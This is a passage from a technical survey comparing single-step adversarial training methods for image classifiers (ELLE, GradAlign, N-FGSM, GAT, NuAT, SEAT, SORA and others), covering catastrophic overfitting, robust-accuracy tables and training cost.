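ELLE still suffers catastrophic overfitting if λ is too small. This happened at some radii with λ set to 100 or 1,000 on CIFAR-10, and to 200, 2,000 or 10,000 on SVHN. Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose 5,000 for the CIFAR datasets and 20,000 for SVHN, where 10,000 was the next lower value they tried. They tuned λ on 1,024 images held out from the training set, which is cleaner than GradAlign's tuning on test images.

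A very large λ prevents the collapse but makes the model less accurate. With λ = 100,000 on CIFAR-10 and 200,000 on SVHN, no run collapsed, but PGD-20 accuracy dropped at the smaller radii. At λ = 100,000, a squared gap of 0.0001 adds 10 to the training loss, while a network that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a loss of only 2.3 and a gap of zero. The total loss is therefore lower for a flat, unconfident network than for an accurate one with slight curvature. The drop is clearest at small radii because FGSM training does not collapse there even without the penalty, and the network has more accuracy to lose.

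Abad Rocamora and colleagues recommend values between 4,000 and 20,000 for all the datasets they tried. They sometimes went outside that range when combining ELLE with other methods. For example, they used 50,000 to stabilize a wide network trained with GAT, a 2020 single-step method that penalizes changes in the logits.

### ELLE-A: raising λ only when the gap jumps

In the first 15 epochs of their CIFAR-10 run, plain FGSM training had a squared gap about ten times that of ELLE, yet it had not collapsed. ELLE was therefore straightening the loss at a stage when FGSM training did not need it. ELLE-A, the adaptive version, keeps λ low until the gap rises abnormally:

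- λ starts at 0.
- For each batch, the software compares the squared gap with the values from all earlier batches. If it exceeds their mean by more than two standard deviations, λ jumps to a preset maximum.
- Otherwise λ is multiplied by a decay rate of 0.99.

After a jump, λ halves in about 69 batches and falls to 2% of its maximum within one CIFAR-10 epoch, unless another jump occurs.

The rule reacts to sudden jumps, so it might miss a slow rise in the gap. A collapse it missed would add very large values to the history, which would raise the threshold for the next jump. The signal may also come late, since the mixture gap reacted later than gradient alignment in the run that Teymourian and colleagues followed batch by batch. None of these weaknesses caused a collapse in the ELLE paper's experiments once the maximum λ was high enough (4,000 on CIFAR-10 and 20,000 on SVHN).

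The argument for ELLE-A at large radii is that nonlinearity is more frequent there but still intermittent. In wide networks trained at 8/255, 16/255 and 26/255, λ jumped more often as the radius grew. A constant λ large enough for the times when it jumped would also restrict the network during the rest of training.

The paper's AutoAttack results only partly support the abstract's claim that the adaptive rule greatly improves performance, especially at large radii. On CIFAR-10, ELLE-A gained 1.5 points over ELLE at 8/255 and 1.8 at 10/255, but from 14/255 upwards the difference was usually half a point or less, though it gained 1.8 points at 20/255. At the largest radius on SVHN and on CIFAR-100, ELLE-A did worse than ELLE.

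### Against the other linearity penalties

The main experiments use a PreAct ResNet-18 and three random seeds. The short schedule has 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 15 on SVHN. The radii go up to 26/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 12/255 on SVHN. For LLR, Abad Rocamora and colleagues skipped the compute-heavy search and penalized the squared linearization error at a random point, so their version is weaker than the method Qin and colleagues proposed.

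The comparison also includes N-FGSM, a 2022 method with no penalty. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) describes it as FGSM with a random start from a box twice as wide as the allowed one, a step of size ε, and no clipping. A pixel value can therefore change by up to 3ε during training. N-FGSM takes no more compute than FGSM with an ordinary random start. De Palma and colleagues say that this noise prevents collapse at smaller radii, but that larger radii still require explicit penalties such as GradAlign or ELLE.

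| CIFAR-10, short schedule | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Clean, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR, random point | 42.18% | 75.02% | 16.92% | 42.81 ± 9.62% |
| CURE | 43.60% | 77.74% | 18.25% | 52.49% |
| GradAlign | 44.66% | 80.50% | 17.46 ± 1.71% | 44.35 ± 15.32% |
| ELLE | 42.78 ± 0.95% | 80.13% | 18.28% | 59.73% |
| ELLE-A | 44.32% | 79.81% | 18.03% | 59.21% |
| N-FGSM | 44.81% | – | 20.59% | 61.24% |
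| PGD-10 | 46.95% | 79.11% | 24.77% | 59.64% |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, plain ELLE is about 2 points less robust than GradAlign, and ELLE-A nearly matches GradAlign. GradAlign is also more robust than both versions at every other radius up to 18/255 except 16/255, though its lead over ELLE-A is usually less than a point.

At 16/255 the penalties give almost the same robust accuracy, but ELLE's clean accuracy is 7 points higher than CURE's. Its lead over GradAlign is doubtful. GradAlign's clean accuracy varies enough between runs to suggest that at least one trained badly, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own GradAlign models reached 58.46% clean accuracy at this radius. Their accuracy under AutoAttack was 20.56%, compared with 18.28% for ELLE. The two papers used the same architecture and number of epochs, but the maximum learning rate was 0.3 in the original GradAlign runs and 0.2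 here.

N-FGSM has higher robust and clean accuracy than ELLE at 16/255, and PGD-10 is 6.5 points more robust than ELLE with the same clean accuracy.

### Across datasets and radii

These are AutoAttack accuracies from the same short schedule:

| Dataset and radius | ELLE | ELLE-A | GradAlign | N-FGSM | N-FGSM + ELLE-A | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 12/255 | 27.13% | 28.17% | 28.63% | 30.56% | 30.61% | 33.55% |
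| CIFAR-10, 20/255 | 13.01% | 14.80% | 11.57% | 13.30% | 12.88% | 13.55 ± 7.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 26/255 | 11.71% | 12.25% | 10.00% | 10.96% | 12.03% | 14.42% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 20.01% | 21.04% | 13.67 ± 9.69% | 21.45% | 21.26% | 22.05% |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 8.94% | 8.93% | 3.72 ± 3.84% | 9.98% | 9.78% | 10.86% |
| CIFAR-100, 26/255 | 3.64% | 2.87% | 1.00% | 1.17 ± 1.65% | 4.37% | 6.09% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 41.77% | 42.55% | 27.92 ± 19.63% | 46.45% | 46.70% | 53.00% |
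| SVHN, 12/255 | 22.20% | 19.97% | 21.20% | 21.18% | 26.35% | 32.98% |

Neither version of ELLE collapsed at any radius on any of the three datasets, while on CIFAR-100 GradAlign failed at several radii and N-FGSM became unstable from 20/255. But where N-FGSM trains stably, it is more robust than both versions of ELLE. It beats them at every radius up to 18/255 on the CIFAR datasets and up to 10/255 on SVHN, where its lead at 8/255 is about 4 points.

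GradAlign's low averages come largely from single failed runs. On SVHN at 8/255, one run at 0% and two at 42% would give almost exactly the reported mean of 27.92% and standard deviation of 19.63. On CIFAR-100 at the same radius, the figures fit one run at 0% and two at about 20.5%. The successful runs would then have been about as robust as ELLE. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported no such failure on SVHN in five runs at 8/255.

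GradAlign's λ is hard to choose at the largest CIFAR-10 radii. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried seven values from 0.25 to 16 at 26/255, and only λ = 1 avoided both catastrophic overfitting and a constant classifier. With that value, GradAlign reached 15.90% under PGD-20, compared with 17.80% for ELLE. Extending Andriushchenko and Flammarion's interpolation formula to this radius would give a λ of about 36, far into the range that produced constant classifiers. A well-tuned GradAlign is about 2 points behind ELLE at 26/255, much closer than the 10.00% in the table would imply.

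Some of ELLE's improvements at large radii are also close to what a constant classifier would score. On CIFAR-10, ELLE-A's 12.25% at 26/255 is only 2.25 points above the 10% a constant classifier would get. On SVHN, its 19.97% at 12/255 is about 1.5 points above the 18.50% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured for a constant classifier. Such radii may not be a sensible target either. Abad Rocamora and colleagues inspected attacked images at 26/255 and found that the changes were visible but did not clearly alter what a person would see. But they also cite a 2022 study in which attacks of 24/255 or more could change the correct label of low-contrast images.

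### Long training

The long schedule has 200 epochs, with the learning rate cut tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. N-FGSM now collapsed at radii from 8/255 on SVHN and from 18/255 on CIFAR-10, and ELLE did not collapse in any setting. For a wide network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-20 was:

| Long schedule, WideResNet-28-10 | N-FGSM | ELLE |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 41.86% | 39.41% |
| 16/255 | 13.75% | 18.82% |
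| 26/255 | 0.00% | 14.25% |

ELLE again has lower accuracy than N-FGSM at 8/255, where N-FGSM does not collapse, and higher accuracy at the two larger radii. In long training, ELLE-A had lower final accuracy than ELLE, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. A weaker penalty apparently allows more of this overfitting, so ELLE-A's advantage at moderate radii in the short schedule does not carry over to long training.

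GradAlign with its default λ was erratic in another 200-epoch schedule with a cosine learning rate. It collapsed at several radii, including 8/255 and 16/255, and became a constant classifier at 24/255 and 26/255. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also trained ELLE and N-FGSM for 1,000 epochs at 18/255, 22/255 and 26/255. N-FGSM repeatedly lost and regained its robustness within a few epochs, while ELLE only lost robustness slowly, through robust overfitting.

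### Adding ELLE-A to other methods

Because ELLE-A is a separate term in the loss, it can be added to other single-step methods. Combining it with N-FGSM gave the paper's strongest single-step result on SVHN, raising AutoAttack accuracy at 12/255 from 21.18% to 26.35%. On CIFAR-10, adding ELLE-A changed N-FGSM's robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point at every radius from 2/255 to 20/255.

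At 26/255, the benefit of adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM depended on the architecture. On the PreAct ResNet-18, it raised robust accuracy by only 1.1 points and lowered clean accuracy from 37.73% to 26.77%. On the wide network, where N-FGSM alone had mostly collapsed, it raised robust accuracy from 3.31% to 12.22% and clean accuracy from 27.96% to 33.50%.

Some methods remain weak even when ELLE-A prevents their collapse. Adding ELLE-A to GAT at 16/255 raised robust accuracy from 0.54% to 13.83%, still 7 points below N-FGSM without any penalty. Adding it to a single-step version of TRADES at 8/255 raised robust accuracy from 0.01% to 17.55%, less than half of what ELLE-A reaches with plain FGSM examples.

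### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 15 epochs and tested it with PGD-50-10. They did not include GradAlign or PGD-10 training in this comparison.

| ImageNet | Robust, 2/255 | Clean, 2/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.61% | 63.66% | 5.23 ± 4.15% | 48.85% |
| N-FGSM | 44.54% | 61.11% | 13.32 ± 1.21% | 43.29% |
| ELLE-A | 41.49% | 62.05% | 12.40 ± 1.78% | 42.40 ± 6.36% |
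| N-FGSM + ELLE-A | 42.20% | 58.95% | 14.58 ± 1.10% | 38.04% |

At 2/255, plain FGSM does not collapse, and adding ELLE-A slightly lowers both its clean and robust accuracy. Adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM lowers each by more than 2 points. At 8/255, plain FGSM collapses. Adding ELLE-A prevents this, but so does N-FGSM without a regularizer. Combining ELLE-A with N-FGSM gives the highest robust accuracy, 1.3 points above N-FGSM alone, but that gain is about one standard deviation, and clean accuracy is 5 points lower.

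### An independent re-run

ELLE was less reliable when other researchers implemented it. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, which trains a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, ELLE averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27 over three seeds. GradAlign reached 47.99% and N-FGSM 47.77%, both with standard deviations below 1 point. The ELLE figures are consistent with two successful runs at about 47% and one failed run at about 3%.

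The failed run would have been hard to spot with PGD alone. Under the same interpretation, it scored about 47% under PGD-10 and 37% under PGD-50, so its apparent robustness came mostly from gradient masking. Choosing checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy, as the benchmark does, would not have excluded it.

The benchmark's training recipe may have contributed. It averages the weights over training and applies label smoothing, which mixes the correct label with the other classes and so changes the scale of the loss. ELLE's penalty depends on that scale, so a λ tuned for one recipe can be too weak for another.

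## Other low-cost penalties and signals

GradAlign and ELLE are designed to keep the loss linear around each training image, and both add computation to FGSM training. Several methods aim for stability by penalizing a related quantity, such as how far an attack moves the network's outputs. SORA (2026) uses measured curvature to choose the length of the attack step, without a penalty.

### Penalizing output changes: GAT and NuAT

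Gaurang Sriramanan and colleagues proposed guided adversarial training (GAT) in 2020 and nuclear-norm adversarial training (NuAT) in 2021. Both compute the classification loss on the clean image and add a penalty on how far a single-step attack moves the network's outputs. GAT penalizes the squared distance:

ℓ(x) + λ · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the vector of outputs, one per class. NuAT puts the output changes for a whole batch into a matrix, with one row per image, and penalizes its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Suppose an attack moves the outputs of two images by a distance of 1 each. The sum of the squared distances is 2 whatever the directions, but the nuclear norm is 2 if the two changes are perpendicular and 1.41 if they are parallel. NuAT therefore penalizes changes of the same size more when they are spread over more directions. Neither penalty contains an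 input gradient, so neither needs double backpropagation.

If a network's logits barely move, its loss is nearly flat, because cross-entropy can change by at most √2 times the distance they move. A linear loss can be steep, so it does not require smooth outputs. The two-class linear classifier described earlier has perfectly aligned gradients, and FGSM finds its worst perturbation, but if its weights are large, its outputs move a long way and GAT would penalize it heavily.

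Both penalties also evaluate the network only at the point where the attack lands. In the collapsed network that Teymourian and colleagues tested, the loss was low at that point and high on the way to it. Such a network can score well on both terms of GAT's objective because it classifies the clean image correctly and gives similar outputs for the attacked one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 0.54% for GAT at 16/255, which shows that it can collapse. A network whose outputs barely changed anywhere in the box would be robust even with misaligned gradients, but a single-step attack cannot check the whole box.

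You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, trained both methods on a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs at 8/255, keeping the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on validation images:

| Training method | Clean, CIFAR-10 | PGD-50-10, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 81.64% | 53.30% | 47.96% | 22.87% |
| NuAT | 82.99% | 49.60% | 47.70% | 18.79% |
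| GradAlign | 82.93% | 47.74% | 45.75% | 23.43% |
| PGD-10 | 81.53% | 51.82% | 48.33% | 24.22% |

On CIFAR-10, GAT and NuAT are about 2 points more robust than GradAlign under AutoAttack and nearly match PGD-10 training. PGD-50-10 overstates GAT's robustness by 5 points. On CIFAR-100 both fall behind GradAlign, and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, GAT reaches 12.62% and NuAT 13.50%, compared with 16.46% for GradAlign. The penalty weight may be part of the reason. Teymourian and colleagues found that NuAT's usual λ of 4 suits datasets with about ten classes but makes training fail on datasets with more, so they lowered it to 1.

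Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, got much worse results from GAT on CIFAR-10, with 75.9% clean accuracy and 39.0% under AutoAttack after 60 epochs. They suspected that GAT's penalty is too severe because it restrains the outputs in every direction. However, You and Lee's longer run reached 81.64% clean accuracy, so the training recipe is a likelier cause.

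Two related methods also penalize outputs. LAW, by Xiaojun Jia and colleagues (2024), combines automatic weight averaging with a Lipschitz penalty, which limits how fast the outputs can change with the input. AAER, by Lin, Yu and Liu, targets abnormal adversarial examples with a penalty that grows with their share of the batch, how far the attack lowers their loss, and how much farther their outputs move than those of normal examples.

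### SEAT: linearization error at the attack point

SEAT, which stands for stable and efficient adversarial training, penalizes linearity violations directly. Li and Yu add LLR's linearization error to single-step training:

λ · |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − gᵀδ|

LLR searches the box for the δ with the largest error, and that search failed with only one step. SEAT makes do with one step because it also trains on attacked images, so the penalty does not have to produce all the robustness. Each weight update runs as follows:

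1. Draw a random starting point δ in the box.
2. Compute a margin loss at x + δ (the highest wrong logit minus the correct one) and add the penalty.
3. Take one step of size 1.25ε along the sign of the gradient of that sum with respect to δ. The result is the attack δ*.
4. Update the weights to reduce the cross-entropy at x + δ* plus the penalty, with λ = 0.5.

A variant adds flooding, which replaces the cross-entropy L with |L − b| + b for a small constant b. When L falls below b, the gradient changes sign and training raises L again, which keeps the training loss from reaching zero.

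Step 3 does not need double backpropagation, because g does not depend on δ. Step 4 does need it as Li and Yu write the objective. Up to its sign, the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights is

λ · [ ∇θℓ(x + δ*) − ∇θℓ(x) − (∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x) · δ* ]

and the last term is a mixed second derivative. A programmer could remove it by treating g as a constant. The penalty would then pull the two loss values towards the predicted difference, but it could not adjust the slope at the clean image. Li and Yu do not specify which version they used.

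The reported timings suggest, but do not establish, that SEAT avoids double backpropagation. An epoch took 1.5 minutes with SEAT, 1.3 with FGSM and 3.3 with GradAlign. The extra 0.2 minutes over FGSM is very little for double backpropagation, but it is also little for the ordinary backward pass that SEAT needs to compute g at the clean image. SEAT could avoid double backpropagation in any case, because the penalty needs only the slope along δ. The finite difference [ℓ(x + hδ) − ℓ(x)]/h estimates that slope from loss values, much as Finlay and Oberman estimated the length of the gradient.

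Li and Yu blame catastrophic overfitting on FGSM's fixed step and describe their penalty as coupled with a scaled step. In the algorithm, however, the step stays at 1.25ε throughout. The scaling is only implicit in a bound they derive, by which the linearization error is at most

(ε + ‖δ‖/√n) · Σ|gᵢ|

where n is the number of pixel values. The proof is unsound. It replaces the real change in loss with the linear prediction, although the difference between them is what the bound is supposed to limit. It also assumes that ‖g‖ is at most Σ|gᵢ|/√n, and this inequality points the wrong way. If only one entry of g is nonzero, ‖g‖ equals Σ|gᵢ|, which on CIFAR-10 is 55 times the supposed limit. The case for SEAT therefore rests on its experiments.

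In those experiments, Li and Yu trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. GradAlign and both versions of SEAT ran for 30 epochs and TRADES for 100:

| Training method | Clean | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 79.5% | 46.8% | 44.1% |
| SEAT | 79.4% | 49.6% | 44.3% |
| SEAT with flooding | 78.9% | 50.9% | 45.8% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.0% | 49.0% | 46.4% |

SEAT leads GradAlign by 2.8 points under PGD-50-10 but by only 0.2 under AutoAttack. Adding flooding to SEAT widens the AutoAttack lead to 1.7 points, but Li and Yu did not add flooding to GradAlign, so the larger gap does not measure the effect of the linearity penalty. The claim that SEAT matches ten-step training in 3% of the training time appears to compare 30 epochs of SEAT with 100 epochs of TRADES. Each SEAT epoch took 11% as long as a TRADES epoch.

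Removing the linearity penalty from the full SEAT method lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 45.8% to 42.2%. The model did not collapse, so at this radius the random start and the other components were enough for stability, and the penalty only added robustness. A comparison at larger training radii with five random seeds is a better test of stability. There, SEAT avoided the catastrophic overfitting that affected FGSM with and without a random start. On Tiny ImageNet, SEAT reached 19.39% accuracy under PGD-20, about the same as the 19.84% for PGD-10 training, and its clean accuracy was 6 points higher.

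### A quadratic upper bound on the adversarial loss

You and Lee replace the training loss on attacked images with an upper bound on it. The bound follows from the shape of cross-entropy as a function of the logits. Let z be the logits for the clean image and z′ those for the attacked one. Let p be the probabilities computed from z, and y a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. By Taylor's theorem,

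ℓ(z′) = ℓ(z) + (z′ − z)ᵀ(p − y) + ½ (z′ − z)ᵀM(z′ − z)

M is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits, not the input, at some point between z and z′. If q is the vector of probabilities at that point, M has entries qᵢ − qᵢ² on its diagonal and −qᵢqⱼ elsewhere. The absolute values in column j add up to 2qⱼ(1 − qⱼ), which is never more than ½. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix cannot exceed its largest column sum of this kind, so the last term is at most ¼‖z′ − z‖² and

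ℓ(z′) ≤ ℓ(z) + (z′ − z)ᵀ(p − y) + ¼ ‖z′ − z‖²

Suppose a two-class network outputs logits of 2 and 0 for a clean image, and the first logit is for the correct class. If the attack changes them to 1.5 and 0.5, the loss is 0.31 and the bound is 0.37. If the attack changes them to 0.5 and 1.5, the loss is 1.31 and the bound is 1.61. The bound gets looser as the logits move farther from their clean values.

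The last term of the bound is GAT's squared distance, applied to logits and weighted by ¼. By the chain rule, the middle term is approximately gᵀδ, the first-order rise in loss. Writing this term with logits avoids double backpropagation, because p − y comes from the forward pass on the clean image. Neither term measures linearity, since a network with steep, perfectly linear logits would have a large bound. However, You and Lee found that training on the bound indirectly reduced curvature. The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 1,000 test images, was generally smaller.

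The bound limits the loss at the perturbation the attack finds, not the largest loss in the box, so minimizing it does not fix a single-step attack that misses the maximum. The results below are consistent with this. They use the same 100-epoch training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with accuracy under attack measured by AutoAttack.

| Training method | Clean, usual loss | Robust, usual loss | Clean, bound | Robust, bound |
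|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 84.32% | 43.34% | 71.13% | 38.48% |
| N-FGSM | 81.21% | 45.17% | 80.76% | 47.00% |
| GradAlign | 82.93% | 45.75% | 79.75% | 47.33% |
| ELLE-A | 82.14% | 43.52% | 77.60% | 45.51% |
| PGD-10 | 81.53% | 48.33% | 80.24% | 49.91% |

The bound adds 1.6 to 2 points of robust accuracy to every method in the table except FGSM with a random start, which loses 5 points. You and Lee attribute that loss to poor adversarial examples, which lead the bound to smooth the wrong regions. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because on a wide network the bound raised the same method from 45.18% to 46.65%.

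To recover clean accuracy, You and Lee also tried shifting gradually from the bound to the usual loss during training. With GradAlign, this gave 81.83% clean and 46.74% robust accuracy, about 1 point less clean accuracy for 1 point more robust accuracy. The tradeoff was worse on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy with GradAlign fell 5.3 points and robust accuracy rose 1.7 points.

Some of the reported gains are less certain than they appear in the tables. You and Lee give no spread across random seeds. In a separate comparison of radii, their N-FGSM baseline scored 48.98% at 8/255 instead of 45.17%, a difference larger than the gain from the bound. On Tiny ImageNet, the results for ELLE-A with the bound are identical to those for N-FGSM with the bound in all five accuracy columns, which is almost certainly a copying error. The improvement for PGD-10 training follows the theory more closely,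 shrinking steadily from 2.1 points at 4/255 to 0.7 at 16/255, as expected if the bound loosens with the radius.

### PertAlign: a warning signal from existing gradients

GAT, NuAT, SEAT and the quadratic bound all change the training loss. Teymourian and colleagues proposed PertAlign as a way to monitor linearity without changing it. PertAlign is the cosine

cos( ∇ℓ(x + η), ∇ℓ(x + η + δ) )

where η is the random start and δ is the attack step. FGSM training with a random start already computes the first gradient to build the attack. The second comes almost free from the weight update. That backward pass already reaches the weights of the first layer, and extending it through that layer gives the gradient at the attacked image.

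PertAlign and GradAlign both depend on how much the Hessian rotates the gradient, as in the earlier expansion of the cosine. GradAlign measures this rotation at a random point and penalizes it, whereas PertAlign measures it between the two ends of the attack step without penalizing it, and so needs no double backpropagation. PertAlign gets this measurement during the weight update, so it can affect only later batches.

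In the batch-by-batch FGSM run described earlier, PertAlign began to fall at the same batch as gradient alignment, so it also gave about 50 batches of warning, or about an eighth of an epoch at 128 images per batch. The share of abnormal adversarial examples and the divergence between clean and attacked predictions reacted only after the FGSM and PGD accuracies had separated. The paper's accounts of ELLE's mixture gap are inconsistent. According to the main text, it reacted later, but according to the appendix, it started to rise at the same time and peaked much later.

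PertAlign's advantage over GradAlign as a signal is therefore that it takes less compute, not that it warns earlier. The 50-batch lead also comes from one run. In traces from other datasets and architectures, PertAlign drops along with PGD accuracy, and in one case it recovers and drops again as the network does, but these traces do not give a lead time. Teymourian and colleagues suggest using the signal to decide when to switch temporarily to PGD training, which would avoid repeated PGD evaluations.

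### SORA: adjusting the step instead of the loss

SORA, short for second-order adaptive, uses the same two gradients to choose the attack's step size. Let s be the sign of the input gradient g at the random start, and suppose the loss is quadratic along s. After a step of size α, the loss has risen by

α · Σ|gᵢ| + ½α² · sᵀHs

If the loss bends downwards, this is largest at α* = −Σ|gᵢ| / sᵀHs. No one has to compute the Hessian, because the gradient g′ at the end of the step contains the same information. Substituting g′ = g + αHs gives

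α* = α / (1 − r), with r = sᵀg′ / Σ|gᵢ|

The ratio r is the slope of the loss at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start. For the loss change t − 2t² used earlier, the slope goes from 1 to −3 over a full step from t = 0 to t = 1. So r = −3 and α* = 1/4, which is where that loss peaks. If r is 1 or more, the loss is linear or bends upwards, and the longest allowed step is best.

Computing α* for the current batch and then attacking again would need another gradient. SORA avoids this by using estimates from earlier batches:

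1. Draw a random start from the box and compute g there.
2. For each pixel value, draw a step size at random between 0 and the current α*, and move in the direction of the sign of g. Clip the result to valid pixel values, but not to the box.
3. Update the weights on the attacked images and keep g′ from the backward pass.
4. Update a moving average v of r, giving the new value a weight of 5%.
5. For later batches, set α* to 0.02/(1 − v), up to a maximum of 2ε.

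The random step sizes in step 2 address what Teymourian and colleagues call epsilon overfitting, in which a collapsed network resists steps of the training size but fails against shorter ones. They justify the lag by noting that the weights change little between updates and that collapse affects all images at once, so an estimate from one batch can be used for the next. An old value of r loses half its influence after about 14 batches, which is short compared with the 50-batch warning. But v is an average over images, so the rule cannot respond to a few images with unusually curved losses.

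At ε = 8/255, α* stays at its maximum of 16/255 unless v falls below about 0.68 (a drop in slope of about a third over the step). When v is 0, α* is about 5/255. SORA therefore shortens the attack so that it does not jump over the peak, rather than straightening the loss. This lets the network keep training on useful adversarial examples and recover.

On CIFAR-10 this mechanism was almost never active. α* stayed at its maximum apart from a few early batches, so SORA amounted to FGSM with a random start and random step sizes. At 8/255 it reached 79.90% clean accuracy and 48.64% under PGD-10, compared with 79.05% and 48.73% for N-FGSM. At 16/255 it had higher clean accuracy than N-FGSM (67.66% against 61.20%) but lower robust accuracy (27.12% against 29.23%).

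On PathMNIST, a dataset of small images of colorectal tissue, α* changed throughout training, and removing the step-size rule cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random step sizes instead lowered it only to 45.35%.

SORA has its own settings in place of the penalty weight λ. On CIFAR-10, raising the maximum step size from 1.5ε to 2.5ε lowered clean accuracy from about 84% to 76% and raised PGD-10 accuracy from about 46% to 49%. Teymourian and colleagues chose the constant 0.02 on PathMNIST, because CIFAR-10 results gave no information about it, and kept it for every dataset. With 0.05 instead, PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST dropped to 19.90%, because α* then starts to shrink only once the slope has fallen by about 80%.

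## Training cost compared with multi-step training

Papers on single-step training usually compare running times with PGD-10. PGD-2 is a harder baseline to beat because, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its robust accuracy is 1.6 points lower than PGD-10's and it needs about a quarter of the passes. FGSM needs one pass fewer than PGD-2, so a penalty added to FGSM improves on PGD-2 only if it takes less time than that pass or works at radii where PGD-2 collapses.

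### Passes per batch

One unit is again one forward and one backward pass on a batch. An input gradient that needs double backpropagation takes more than one unit. The passes that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues counted for their gradient-norm penalty come to 2.5 units, which fits their measured times. Using 2.5 units for every such gradient gives these rough totals:

| Training method | Work per batch | Units | Multiple of FGSM |
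|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, N-FGSM | one attack step, one weight update | 2 | 1 |
| PGD-2 | two attack steps, one weight update | 3 | 1.5 |
| FGSM + ELLE | one attack step, weight gradients at four points | 5 | 2.5 |
| LLR, 2 search steps | one gradient with double backpropagation, two search steps, the final point | 5.5 | 2.75 |
| FGSM + GradAlign | two gradients with double backpropagation, weight gradient at the FGSM example | 6 | 3 |
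| PGD-10 | ten attack steps, one weight update | 11 | 5.5 |
| LLR, 10 search steps | one gradient with double backpropagation, ten search steps, the final point | 13.5 | 6.75 |

GradAlign's total matches the threefold slowdown that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured on an NVIDIA V100. ELLE's total is higher than three extra forward passes alone would make it, because training also needs a backward pass for each of the three points.

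By this count, every penalty in the table takes more compute than PGD-2. ELLE takes as much as PGD-4, and GradAlign takes as much as PGD-5.

Counting forward and backward passes also makes multi-step training look slower than it is. In a convolutional network, a full forward and backward pass has three parts that take roughly equal time: the forward computation, the gradients with respect to each layer's input, and the gradients with respect to the weights. An attack step can skip the weight gradients, in which case PGD-2 training takes about 1.4 times as long as FGSM training, and PGD-10 training about 4.6 times as long.

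### GradAlign against PGD-2 and PGD-10

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained the four methods below on CIFAR-10 with the same network and 30-epoch schedule. They measured robust accuracy under PGD-50-10 and averaged it over five seeds.

| Training method | Units | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-2 | 3 | 82.15% | 48.43 ± 0.40% | 68.65 ± 5.83% | 9.92 ± 14.00% |
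| FGSM + GradAlign | 6 | 81.00% | 47.58 ± 0.24% | 58.46% | 28.88 ± 0.70% |
| PGD-2 + GradAlign | 7 | 81.16% | 47.76 ± 0.77% | 61.38% | 29.80 ± 0.42% |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 81.88% | 50.04 ± 0.79% | 60.28% | 33.24 ± 0.52% |

At 8/255, PGD-2 needs half as many passes as GradAlign and has slightly higher clean and robust accuracy. Its 0.85-point lead in robust accuracy is small for a test on 1,000 images, but GradAlign would have to be clearly more robust to justify twice the compute. PGD-10's robust accuracy is about 2.5 points higher than GradAlign's, and it takes less than twice as many passes.

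At 16/255, PGD-2 is too unreliable to use without a safeguard. GradAlign is stable there and takes 55% to 65% as long as PGD-10, depending on how long an attack step takes, but its robust accuracy is 4.4 points lower than PGD-10's.

Adding GradAlign to PGD-2 takes one more unit of compute than adding it to FGSM. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the extra step raises robust accuracy by about 1 point and clean accuracy by about 3 points. On SVHN at 12/255, it raises robust accuracy more, from 24.04% to 31.26%. The penalty can also be much weaker when the attack has two steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used λ = 0.1 with PGD-2 on CIFAR-10, compared with λ = 2 for FGSM at 16/255.

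The experiments include no multi-step attack between two and ten steps, although PGD-5 would fit within the 6 units of compute that GradAlign uses. Qin and colleagues found that four steps were nearly as good as sixteen at 8/255. If four or five steps were also stable at 16/255, GradAlign would save no compute there either.

Early stopping further narrows the difference between PGD-2 and GradAlign. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept the weights from before any collapse, the two methods performed similarly, with GradAlign slightly ahead near 16/255. Early-stopped PGD-2 therefore comes close to GradAlign's robustness using half as many passes, though its clean accuracy is often lower.

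### Measured times for ELLE

Abad Rocamora and colleagues timed CIFAR-10 training on an NVIDIA A100 with the 30-epoch schedule. GradAlign took 15.89 minutes, 3.1 times FGSM's 5.06 minutes, as expected from the number of passes. ELLE took 6.29 minutes, only 1.24 times FGSM's time and about half the factor of 2.5 expected from the number of passes.

ELLE's three extra points probably add little training time because 128 small images do not fully use a large GPU, so it can process the points alongside the FGSM examples. Double backpropagation is harder to speed up this way because its passes have to run one after another. A separate timing of single training steps over five epochs is consistent with this explanation. The extra time for LLR, CURE and GradAlign was in the backward pass, while ELLE's backward time was close to FGSM's, on both a PreAct ResNet-18 and a wide network.

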